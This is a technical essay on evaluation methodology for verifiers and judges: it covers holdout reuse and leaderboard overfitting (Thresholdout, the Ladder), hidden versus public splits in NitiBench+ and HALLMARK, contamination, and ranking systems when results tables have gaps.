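Picking the best of several finished versions inflates a test score somewhat, but using each score to design the next version can inflate it much more. Moritz Hardt's blog post *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains why. A test score is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of the test data, and the model stops being independent once a team changes it in response to a score.

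Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an extreme case that involves no model at all. Suppose a leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a final list that gives, for each item, the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each list kept is right on about 50.6% of the items by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the final list gets about 57% of the hidden labels right, although it would get 50% on new items. The best single list out of 400 would score only about 52%. With k submissions and n labels, the inflation from this attack grows as √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it.

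Even an honest, ordinary-looking analysis can inflate a score on held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. They chose the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training data, then discarded any whose correlation didn't reappear in the held-out data. With 500 attributes, the resulting classifier scored 63% on the same held-out data. Checking the correlations was sensible, but it meant the held-out data were no longer a fair test. A developer makes the same mistake by using a test set to find out which prompts or training sources help a verifier, then scoring the combination on that set.

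### Releasing less information

Collecting a new test set for every check would be safe but expensive. Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which uses one dataset that the analyst can explore freely and one that stays hidden:

1. Compute the score on both datasets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added to it, report the score on the open dataset.
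3. Otherwise, report the score on the hidden dataset, also with noise.

An analyst whose results hold up on the hidden data learns almost nothing about that data. In the experiment with random labels, this procedure prevented the false 63% result. However, it can safely report only a limited number of discrepancies, which grows roughly with the square of the hidden dataset's size. The version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) stops answering after it has reported a fixed number of them.

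A benchmark with a public validation split and a similar hidden test set could use this procedure directly, but the reported accuracies would be less precise. Dwork and colleagues' experiment used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by four percentage points, which is more than the gap between many competing verifiers.

The Ladder is a simpler rule designed for leaderboards. The organizer first chooses a step size, η, and then handles each submission from a team as follows:

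1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If it is lower than the team's published best by more than η, publish the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The first submission always gets a score. Here is an invented example with a step size of one percentage point.

| Submission | Error rate on hidden data | Must be below | Published |
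|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | – | 30% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 29% | 28% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 27% | 28% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 27% | 27% |

After the second and fourth submissions, the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough. The published score can change at most about 1/η times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the labels. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of

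(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n) does. The drawback is that a team can't see small but real improvements.

Since a good step size is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need one. A submission must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two submissions. In their simulation of the random-answer attack with 4,000 labels, this version had only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every submission.

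If the organizer runs the Ladder separately for each team, a team with several accounts can collect feedback through all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε is roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. The organizer would therefore need about ten times as much test data for ten accounts as for one.

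### Benchmarks that survived heavy use

Actual developers have often done much less damage than these results show a determined or careless developer could do. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a 200-team Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. Kaggle had used 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, whereas overfitting would produce the opposite, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Using the Ladder instead of Kaggle's rule changed only a few places in the top ten.

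Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats their old one are in effect already following the Ladder.

The best-known test of whether repeated use inflates benchmark scores comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to repeated use. The reused ImageNet data were the public validation split, because the official test labels were hidden.

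This is reassuring about rankings, but less so for verifiers and judges. The old image test sets had 10,000 and 50,000 images, while many test sets for verifiers and judges have a few hundred items, and repeated scoring inflates results more on small sets. Current language models may also have trained on public test items, which is a separate problem. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) cites a private remake of a public arithmetic benchmark on which several model families did up to 13 percent worse.

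### NitiBench+ and its matched splits

NitiBench+, released in November 2026, tests how well language models answer questions about Thai law, but its design would also work for testing evaluators. The 1,670 items come from court decisions in 17 areas of law. Three language-model judges grade each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric, and the median is the score.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues divided the items into three parts:

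- The test split has 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each area of law. They don't publish it, and they run every model on it themselves.
- The validation split has 498 items, drawn in the same way from those left over. It is public and shares no question with the test split.
- The remaining 672 items are a reserve, to replace the test split if it ever leaks.

To check that the two splits were alike, they ran 13 open-weight models on both, with three answers per item. The differences below are in points on the 10-point scale.

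| What the model could use | Average difference | Largest difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory only | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| The legal sections the court relied on | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| A search tool | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

Matched splits make it possible to detect training on the public one. The difference between a model's two scores has three parts:

validation score − test score = d + m + e

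The term d is how much easier the validation split is than the test split, m is how much more training on the validation split raises the validation score than the test score, and e is chance variation. If the splits are similar, d is close to zero. If a new model then scored 6.4 on validation and 5.4 on the test, the gap would be six times the largest one among the 13 models, and training on the public validation items would be the natural explanation. If the organizers had published their easiest cases, a model that wasn't trained on them could have the same gap.

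The 13 models also show what gap to expect without such training. With memory only or with the search tool, nearly all of them scored higher on validation, by 0.04 to 0.05 points on average, so the validation split is probably a little easier in those settings. A gap of 0.2 for a new model would be hard to interpret, especially because most of the other models on the leaderboard have only one answer per item.

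A small gap doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. Training on some of a benchmark's questions can improve answers to the others, as Chai and colleagues found with TruthfulQA, and this would raise both scores. The court decisions are public records, and the reference answers are word-for-word excerpts from them. A model trained on the decisions would have an advantage on both splits, so comparing the splits could not reveal it.

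The reserve is less useful than its size suggests. Eight of the 17 areas of law have fewer than 87 items, too few for three sets of 29. Securities and finance has 56, so the test and validation splits must have used nearly all of them. A replacement test would therefore have a different mix of cases, and the researchers would have to rerun the old models to compare them with new ones.

### Partly seen papers in HALLMARK

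*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduced a benchmark for citation verifiers, which decide whether a reference accurately describes a real publication. Most of its false references are altered versions of real ones. For example, one type changes a word or two in the title, and another substitutes a different paper's authors.

The benchmark has two main public splits and a hidden split of 454 references, 244 of them false. No false reference in either main public split alters a paper that appears as a valid reference in the other. In the hidden split, however, 109 of the 244 false references alter papers whose correct references are in the public data. Kim and colleagues therefore describe it as a test of new alterations to partly seen papers, not of unseen papers.

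This familiarity could help or hurt a verifier that has trained on the public data. It might detect the changed word because it has memorized the correct title, or accept the reference because the paper is familiar. The difference between its public and hidden scores would combine these effects with any advantage from training on the public items themselves. The organizers could learn more by scoring the 109 references separately from the other 135, although with groups this small they could detect only large differences.

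A hidden split can still overlap with the public data in some respects, so organizers also need to check what the two share, preferably before deciding which items to publish.

### Disclosing earlier exposure

Small teams often build a system and its test set together, so the people who hold the hidden items could also be influenced by them. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. Lee built both an agent that answers business questions from a database and 400 tasks for testing it, 80 of them in the test split. Some questions are ambiguous, and the agent should ask for clarification.

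Before running the test, Lee found that five phrases in the agent's hand-written synonym list appeared in none of the development or validation questions. The phrases matched all 16 ambiguous tasks in the test split and no others. Lee concluded that they could only have come from the test questions, and deleted them from the list.

The phrases could have affected the result a great deal, since the 16 tasks are 20% of the test split and the agent's final lead over a larger model was 23.7 points. Lee doesn't claim that deleting the phrases made the test clean, because knowledge of the test questions may also have influenced which features the agent has. Lee asks readers to treat the result as a single evaluation "with disclosed prior exposure".

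Kim and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. They developed their citation verifier, bibtex-updater, alongside HALLMARK's list of error types, so its checks partly match the errors in the benchmark. They report its scores as an upper bound and leave it out of the ranking. This is better than a warning alone because readers can still compare the other verifiers fairly. Lee couldn't leave the agent out because it is the main subject of Lee's paper. Only new test tasks written by someone else could show how much the exposure helped.

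### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't find label errors in hidden test items, so they must trust the organizers to correct them. When Kim and colleagues audited their labels against live databases, they found that 27 references labeled false in one public split described real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of these as false and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Under the old labels, Sonnet would therefore have had 11 more correct verdicts than Opus on these references, in a split where their F1 scores differ by only 0.3 points. Anyone can check the log of corrections to the public data.

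Hidden labels also prevent readers from re-scoring verifiers under their own definition of a hallucinated citation, which they can do on a public split. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types concern real works with wrong details, such as the wrong conference, and some venues don't count these as hallucinated citations. Kim and colleagues re-scored 20 verifier configurations on a public split, counting any flag on these references as a false positive. Sixteen of the 20 changed rank, and bibtex-updater replaced a combined system at the top.

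Access to a hidden test can be unequal as well. A model joins the NitiBench+ leaderboard only when Akarajaradwong and colleagues choose to run it. They also keep the search system private, so other researchers can't reproduce the search results even on the validation split. Organizers can favor large companies without intending to. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an audit of Chatbot Arena that found some companies had tested dozens of private versions and published only the best. Testing many versions gives a company more chances at a lucky high score than a developer with one attempt has.

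Finally, organizers who test a company's model through its online service must send the company the questions. Thirteen of the 33 models on the NitiBench+ leaderboard are available only this way. The answers may have been exposed too. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used an Anthropic model to extract the questions and reference answers from the court decisions, and their three judges are models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The judges presumably need the court's verdict to decide whether an answer matches it.

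None of this means that a company has trained on the items, but if one had trained on the whole benchmark, its validation and test scores would both rise, and the gap between them would not show it. Organizers can ask companies not to store the questions, but they have little way to check. They could avoid the problem by testing only models they can run on their own computers, but NitiBench+ would then lose the seven highest-scoring models on its leaderboard.

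## Why results are missing and what the gaps do to averages

Leaving closed models out of NitiBench+ would remove whole rows from its leaderboard. More often, a results table includes a system but lacks a usable score for it on some datasets. These gaps can change which system has the highest average, and how badly they distort a comparison depends on why the scores are missing.

### Causes of missing cells

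Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, list practical reasons for gaps in language benchmarks, including the cost of experiments, private data, and datasets that need specialist knowledge. For verifiers, judges and detectors, six causes matter most:

- The system trained on the dataset, so its score would not be zero-shot.
- The system's output does not fit the task. A judge trained to choose between two answers has no obvious way to label one answer true or false.
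- The test labels came from the system itself, so the score would measure how well it agrees with itself.
- The code or weights are closed. Some hallucination detectors read a language model's internal activity, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.
- Running the system costs too much. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, timed detectors on up to 100 examples. One that reads the probabilities of a single answer took 4.5 seconds on average, and one that compares the answer with five others took 444 seconds.
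- The original paper used another split, so a score exists but covers different items.

Huang and colleagues left some cells blank because of output format. They tested judges on HaluEval (factual errors), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and SALAD-Bench (safety). The first two require a yes-or-no answer about one text, while SALAD-Bench requires a choice between two responses. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column, which is not in the paper, averages the available scores.

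| Judge | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, summaries | HaluEval, dialogue | ToxicChat | SALAD-Bench | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| PandaLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 69.8 |
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 77.1 | – | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 84.5 |

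On SALAD-Bench, the only dataset where all three have a score, JudgeLM is 16 points behind GPT-4 and 4 points behind Auto-J. Its average is still almost as high as GPT-4's and 13 points higher than Auto-J's, but only because its one score comes from an easier dataset.

Huang and colleagues could have filled these cells, since they adapted the same judges to other formats in their main comparison. Leaving them blank is defensible because a low score might reflect only the unfamiliar format. But someone who needs to screen single texts would still want to know how well JudgeLM does that, whatever causes its errors.

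They left two other cells blank in an experiment where they asked judges to explain before giving a verdict, or showed them worked examples. On PandaLM's human-labeled test set, explanations raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 77.1%, and examples lowered it to 64.9%. The blank cells are for GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test set, where they tried neither change because GPT-4 had written the labels without explanations or examples. If a better prompt led GPT-4 to correct one of its old mistakes, the correction would count as an error. The blanks are therefore justified, but the same problem affects GPT-4's ordinary score on that set, which appears in the same table without a note.

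### Random gaps and selective gaps

Statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing. If a server crash wipes out a few results, the gaps are unrelated to the scores, and the data are missing completely at random. If researchers skip every dataset with long documents to save money, the gaps depend on document length, which the researchers know. The data are then missing at random if, among datasets with documents of similar length, the missing scores are no better or worse than the reported ones. If a developer leaves out a result because it is poor, the gap depends on the missing score itself, and the data are missing not at random.

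Suppose a table covers n datasets and a system has no score on m of them. Its average over the reported datasets differs from its full average by

reported average − full average = (m / n) · (reported average − average of the missing scores).

A verifier that averages 80 on eight datasets and 60 on two others averages 76 across all ten. Omitting the two weak results raises its average to 80. This four-point increase is the fraction of datasets omitted times the difference between the two groups' averages, (2/10) · (80 − 60).

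Comparing two systems only on datasets where both have scores removes the advantage of having been tested on easier data. A system whose weak results were left out still has an advantage, because the remaining datasets are the ones on which it did well.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a poor method look good. It tests a deliberately poor method that deletes the first quarter of every time series and compares the rest by Euclidean distance. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets hand-picked from the archive, but tests on the whole archive confirmed that it was poor. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two standard classifiers on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting beats logistic regression on average, but a report limited to the five datasets most favorable to logistic regression would support the opposite conclusion.

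A paper that reported results on only one dataset could make a weaker verifier look like the better one. One baseline in *TRUE* just measures how many words a text shares with its source. Its ROC AUC averages 63.8 over nine datasets, far below the 81.5 of the T5 model trained on ANLI. But on BEGIN, a set of chatbot responses, word overlap scores 86.4 and the ANLI model 82.6, because the supported responses in BEGIN reuse much more of the source's wording than the unsupported ones.

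Missing results can inflate a system's average even when no one intends to mislead. The three best individual methods in *TRUE* all did worse when the source text was longer than 200 tokens. Long texts also take more computation to process, and a team that drops long-document datasets for that reason will probably raise its system's average.

Gaps caused by contamination usually lower a system's average, because the system would probably have scored well on a dataset it trained on.

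### TRUE with and without two datasets

*TRUE* provides an example of this and reports every score needed to check the effect. One of its verifiers, SummaC-ZS, was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER, so *TRUE* leaves both datasets out of every method's average. The table gives ROC AUC on the development sets for the three best individual methods. Q², which shares its name with one of the datasets, writes questions about a text and checks whether the source gives the same answers.

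| Dataset | ANLI model | SummaC-ZS | Q² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 |
| MNBM | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| QAGS-C | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 |
| QAGS-XSum | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| Q² dataset | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Sum of these nine | 733.1 | 732.8 | 726.1 |
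| FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| VitaminC | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 |
| Sum of all eleven | 914.6 | 923.9 | 895.9 |

Dividing these sums by the number of datasets gives three possible comparisons:

| Datasets in the average | ANLI model | SummaC-ZS | Q² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine that no method trained on | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| All eleven | 83.1 | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| All those the method itself did not train on | 83.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

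*TRUE* uses the nine-dataset average, which is the right one for comparing SummaC-ZS with the other methods on new data. The ANLI model leads, but only by a total of 0.3 points across the nine datasets.

SummaC-ZS leads by 0.8 points on average across all eleven datasets, but only because of VitaminC, where it is 9.6 points ahead. The two methods have the same score on FEVER, so excluding it doesn't change which one leads. The eleven-dataset average could suit someone whose claims resemble VitaminC's, but it is not a zero-shot comparison because it includes data that one of the verifiers was trained on.

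The last row of averages is the most misleading for comparisons because it includes all of each method's zero-shot results, and these cover different datasets. The ANLI model leads SummaC-ZS by 1.7 points almost entirely because its average includes FEVER and VitaminC, two easier datasets that the SummaC-ZS average leaves out. The ANLI model scores 93.2 and 88.3 on them. SummaC-ZS is level with Q² in this row, although it beats Q² by 0.7 points on the nine datasets they share.

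Dropping the two datasets from every method's average also discards useful evidence about methods that weren't trained on them. Neither the ANLI model nor Q² was trained on FEVER or VitaminC, so the best comparison between them uses all eleven datasets. The ANLI model leads by 1.7 points on all eleven, compared with 0.8 on the remaining nine.

Which of the top two ranks first depends on small decisions about which datasets to include. Three of the people who developed the Q² method also labeled the Q² dataset, which might be a reason to exclude it as well. The ANLI model's lead over SummaC-ZS would then grow from 0.03 to 0.6 points. Excluding MNBM instead would put SummaC-ZS ahead by 0.8 points.

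*TRUE* also reports averages on test splits, where missing data reverse the order. Excluding VitaminC, only four datasets have an open test set: FRANK, BEGIN, DialFact and PAWS. On these, SummaC-ZS averages 86.2, Q² 85.2 and the ANLI model 83.8. The order changes because the test average lacks MNBM and QAGS-XSum, two of the ANLI model's best datasets relative to its rivals. The different test items are not the cause, since SummaC-ZS is also first on the development sets of the same four datasets, at 85.9, and the ANLI model is last of the three, at 84.0.

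The ranking also depends on the metric. Q² has the highest accuracy on the nine development sets (75.7%), followed by SummaC-ZS (74.9%) and the ANLI model (74.7%), with thresholds tuned on those same sets. ROC AUC gives the reverse order. The ANLI model and SummaC-ZS are best treated as tied.

### Copying scores from other papers

Researchers often fill gaps by copying scores from earlier papers. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight teams had rerun the comparison models under one setup. These reports cover general language models, but the same problem arises with verifiers and judges.

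Copying a published score takes little work, and it may be the only option when a system is closed or no longer available. The original developers also have the most reason to run their system well. But a copied score is comparable only if the split, prompt, threshold and model version match, and readers can rarely check all four from a results table.

A rerun can also set a baseline too low. Huang and colleagues propose a combined system that sends GPT-4 the half of the cases on which a fine-tuned judge is least confident. They report that this raises Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 72.8% to 93.9%. In their earlier test, Auto-J alone had scored 86.9% with a prompt written for safety questions. The 21-point gain therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of adding GPT-4, although the combined system might also have improved with that prompt.

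In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (February 2025) compared their judge, RISE-Judge, with others on RewardBench. They ran RISE-Judge and the Qwen models themselves and copied the other scores from the benchmark's leaderboard. The table shows the top two judges and, for comparison, Qwen2.5-32B, the general model from the same family as RISE-Judge.

| Model | Source of score | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
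|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-32B | Own run | 92.7 | 96.6 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 98.8 |
| SFR-Judge-70B | Leaderboard | 92.7 | 96.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Own run | 87.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

The table shows RISE-Judge tied with SFR-Judge, although Yu and colleagues describe RISE-Judge's result as state of the art. Averaging the four category scores puts SFR-Judge ahead by less than 0.1 points.

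The two judges probably also had different prompts. Yu and colleagues tried three prompts on RewardBench and got their best result with a detailed Chinese one, similar to the instructions in RISE-Judge's training data. They report that scores varied little between the prompts, but even a small variation can change which of two nearly tied judges ranks higher. The CompassJudger-2 paper gives Qwen2.5-32B a score of 85.6 on the same benchmark, 1.4 points below Yu and colleagues' figure. If two groups' scores for the same model can differ that much, comparing a score from one group's own run with a copied score can't show which judge is better when the gap is a few tenths of a point.

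The comparison with Qwen is more reliable because both scores come from the same team. Yu and colleagues also tested the two stages of their training separately, reaching 87.7 with the first stage alone and 91.8 with the second stage applied to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These results support their claim that the full training improves judging, but they don't show that RISE-Judge is better than SFR-Judge.

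### Running sixteen detectors in one pipeline

Copied scores are particularly hard to use for hallucination detectors. The claims in a fact-checking dataset are the same for everyone, but a hallucination detector usually judges answers that a language model writes during the experiment. Two papers that both use the TriviaQA questions may therefore test detectors on different answers. Li and colleagues list the original experiments for each of their detectors. The SelfCheckGPT experiments used GPT-3's texts about people from Wikipedia, while the SAPLMA experiments used two smaller models and simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. Scores copied from these two papers would have no dataset in common.

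Li and colleagues avoided this in June 2026 by running 16 detectors on 17 datasets in one pipeline. For each question, every detector judged the same answer and was scored against the same label from GPT-4o-mini. Detectors that need several answers all used the same five extra samples.

Their results show that combining scores from different language models would be misleading. SAPLMA and SEP are both small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, their AUCs average 78.4 and 77.8 over the 17 datasets. On answers from Qwen3-8B, they average 75.7 and 62.2. Comparing SAPLMA's Llama score with SEP's Qwen score would give a gap of 16 points, although the two detectors differ by only 0.6 points on Llama.

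A shared pipeline makes the comparison consistent, but its designers' choices affect every score. Li and colleagues adapted some detectors to fit the pipeline and acknowledge that their versions may not match the originals. For example, their simplified form of SAR works with whole answers instead of individual tokens. A low score could therefore reflect the adaptation as well as the method.

Several detectors, including SAPLMA, trained on 60% of each dataset before the test, while others had no training. SAPLMA's score is therefore not zero-shot. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA is 5.2 points ahead of a simple method based on the probability of the answer, but some of that lead may come from training on the target dataset.

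Li and colleagues also used the test set to decide whether a high score from a detector should mean "hallucination" or "correct". As a result, none of their reported AUCs is below 50, even for detectors that ranked answers in the wrong order. The effect is largest on small datasets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test items for Llama-3.2-3B, so a detector that gave random scores would average about 59 under this rule instead of 50. Weak detectors therefore look better than they are, and the differences between weak and strong ones look smaller.

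Li and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on only seven of the 17 datasets, probably because of the cost. Its averages can be compared with those of the smaller models only when theirs are computed over the same seven datasets.

When a rerun is possible, researchers can report it next to the published score for the same dataset. If the two scores agree, the rerun is probably sound and readers can trust its other results more. If the scores differ by several points, researchers should look for a change in prompt, data or version before ranking anything.

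### Dropping a contaminated system or marking its score

Yu and colleagues left some judges out of their RewardBench table because of data leaks, but did not name those judges. Leaving them out prevents a judge that has memorized test items from ranking first. If the table instead included such a judge's high score with a footnote, readers might repeat the score without the footnote.

Readers can't check an exclusion when they don't know which system it affected or what the evidence was. Skywork-Critic-70B is missing from the RewardBench table, but Yu and colleagues evidently had access to it, because it appears in a second table comparing four models on general tests under identical settings. The known overlap between Skywork's training data and RewardBench is a plausible reason for the omission, but readers have to guess. A known overlap may also have had little effect on the scores, as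 with the Skywork reward models.

Exclusions are also hard to apply evenly. RISE-Judge's training data includes PRM800K, a set of step-by-step solutions to math problems, and RewardBench takes some of its math items from the same dataset. Yu and colleagues report that they checked their training data for overlap with the benchmarks, so the test items may have been new to the model. Even so, RISE-Judge's score on those items is not zero-shot at the dataset level. The items belong to the Reasoning category, where RISE-Judge has its largest lead over SFR-Judge. SFR-Judge may have had similar training, but a rule strict enough to exclude other judges for familiar data might also have excluded RISE-Judge.

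It is usually fairer to show the score, mark it clearly and leave it out of the ranking. *TRUE* does this by striking out SummaC-ZS's scores on the affected datasets. Readers can see that the method reached 97.9 on VitaminC, understand why that score is excluded, and recompute the averages if they disagree. SummaC-ZS also keeps its nine valid results, which would have been lost if the method had been dropped.

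The mark for contaminated scores should also apply to any system built from a contaminated one. In *TRUE*, the ensemble of the three best methods scores 96.1 on VitaminC and has no mark, although one of the three, SummaC-ZS, was trained on that dataset. An ensemble of only the other two, Q² and the ANLI model, scores 90.3, so SummaC-ZS adds nearly six points.

If a system's training data overlaps with only some of a benchmark's items, researchers can remove those items and rescore every system on the rest. The original Skywork data matched less than a quarter of RewardBench, so most of the benchmark would have remained usable. Rescoring keeps the contaminated system in the comparison without giving it credit for the known matches. It requires every system's verdict on each item, which a table of copied averages doesn't include.

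## Ranking systems when the table has gaps

Removing contaminated scores leaves gaps in a results table, but readers will still want to know which system is best. Any ranking depends on an assumption about the missing scores. The invented table below gives the scores of three verifiers on four datasets, the first two of which are easier.

| System | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
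|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 92 | 82 | – | – |
| C | – | 78 | 74 | 63 |

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available scores | 75.0 | 87.0 | 71.7 | B, A, C |
| Only the dataset that all three share | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | B, A, C |
| Gaps filled with zero | 75.0 | 43.5 | 53.8 | A, C, B |
| Gaps filled with the dataset's average | 75.0 | 76.9 | 76.5 | B, C, A |
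| Combined partial rankings (points) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | B, C, A |
| Fitted ability and difficulty | 75.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 | B, C, A |

Five of the six methods put B first, but they split three to three on whether A is better than C.

### Averaging scores and dropping datasets

Averaging the available scores assumes that a system's missing datasets are about as hard for it as the others. B has scores only on the two easier datasets, where A averages 85. B is two points better than A on those datasets, and the other ten points of its lead come from having no scores on the two harder ones.

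The same effect puts A ahead of C. A's average includes a 90 on dataset 1, the easiest, where C has no score. On the three datasets they share, C averages 71.7 and A averages 70.

Keeping only the datasets that all systems share removes this distortion, but it assumes that those datasets represent the rest. Here only dataset 2 remains, the one dataset where A beats C. C's better results on datasets 3 and 4 no longer count because B has no scores there. The problem grows with the number of systems, and adding a fourth verifier with no score on dataset 2 would leave no dataset on which to compare them all.

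### Filling the gaps

Filling gaps with zero assumes that a system would have failed completely, while filling them with the dataset's average assumes that it would have done as well as the systems with scores, on average. With averages, B gets 72 and 61.5 on datasets 3 and 4, and C gets 91 on dataset 1. This pulls every incomplete system toward the middle. B beats its rivals on both datasets where it has scores, but it leads C by only 0.4 points because half of its results are now averages.

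A better estimate also uses the system's other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, which fill only 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, starts with a general level for each model and each benchmark. It then adds a correction based on two numbers per model, which can account for strengths such as unusually good performance on coding.

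A method for predicting missing scores was tested by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them. The median error was 4.6 points. When two models were compared on a benchmark using at least one predicted score, their order was right 83.8% of the time, or 92.1% when their true scores differed by at least five points. Verifiers near the top of a leaderboard often differ by much less than five points.

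Predictions are worse for models with few known scores, where they are most needed. For newly released models with a single known score, the median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores, partly because Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

They also trained a second model to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A table could therefore include the reliable predictions, marked as estimates, and leave the other gaps blank.

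All of these tests hide scores that somebody had already published. The true scores for real gaps are unknown, a limitation that *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) acknowledges in its own tests on benchmark tables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that their table overrepresents popular models and benchmarks, which violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for such methods.

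### Comparing two systems at a time

Someone choosing between two verifiers can compare them on every dataset where both have results. This uses more of the data than restricting the comparison to datasets common to all verifiers, and it assumes only that the pair's shared datasets represent the intended use. In the example, B beats A on both of their shared datasets, C beats A on two of three, and B beats C on the only one they share. The order is B, C, A, though B's place above C depends on a single dataset.

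Pairwise results don't always form a ranking. Suppose X beats Y on dataset 1, Y beats Z on dataset 2 and Z beats X on dataset 3, and no pair shares any other dataset. Each comparison is sound, but there is no best system. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces the voting version of this problem to Condorcet in 1785. In a complete table, counting wins can produce such a cycle, but averaging scores can't, because every system is averaged over the same datasets. With gaps, pairwise averages can produce one too, because different pairs are compared on different datasets.

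### Combining partial rankings

Himmi and colleagues developed a method in May 2023 for tables in which some systems have no score on a whole task. It works with ranks instead of scores:

1. On each task, rank the systems that have scores.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps those systems in the same order, with the unscored systems inserted anywhere.
3. For each pair of systems, find the share of these complete rankings that put the first system ahead of the second.
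4. Add up these shares over all tasks and all opponents, and rank the systems by their totals.

The last step is a form of the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats. The share in step 3 is 1 or 0 if both systems have scores, and 0.5 if neither does. If only one has a score and it ranks r-th among k scored systems, the share of rankings that put the unscored system ahead of it is r/(k + 1). Listing every ranking would be impossible for large tables, so Himmi and colleagues calculate the shares from a formula.

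On dataset 1 in the example, B beats A and C has no score. The possible rankings are C-B-A, B-C-A and B-A-C. B beats A in all three and C in two, so it averages 1.67 points. C averages 1 point and A averages 0.33. Over all four datasets, B has 5.67 points, C has 4.33 and A has 2.

An unscored system always gets half of the available points, so the method assumes it would have finished in the middle. Himmi and colleagues give an example with ten systems and four tasks from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, after removing 18 of the 40 scores. The table shows six of the systems.

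| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Rank by plain average | Rank by partial rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 3 | 1 |
| M2 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 6 (tied) | 3 |
| M3 | 89.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 6 (tied) | 2 |
| M5 | – | – | – | – | 10 | 6 |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 1 | 5 |
| M9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | – | 89.0 | 5 | 10 |

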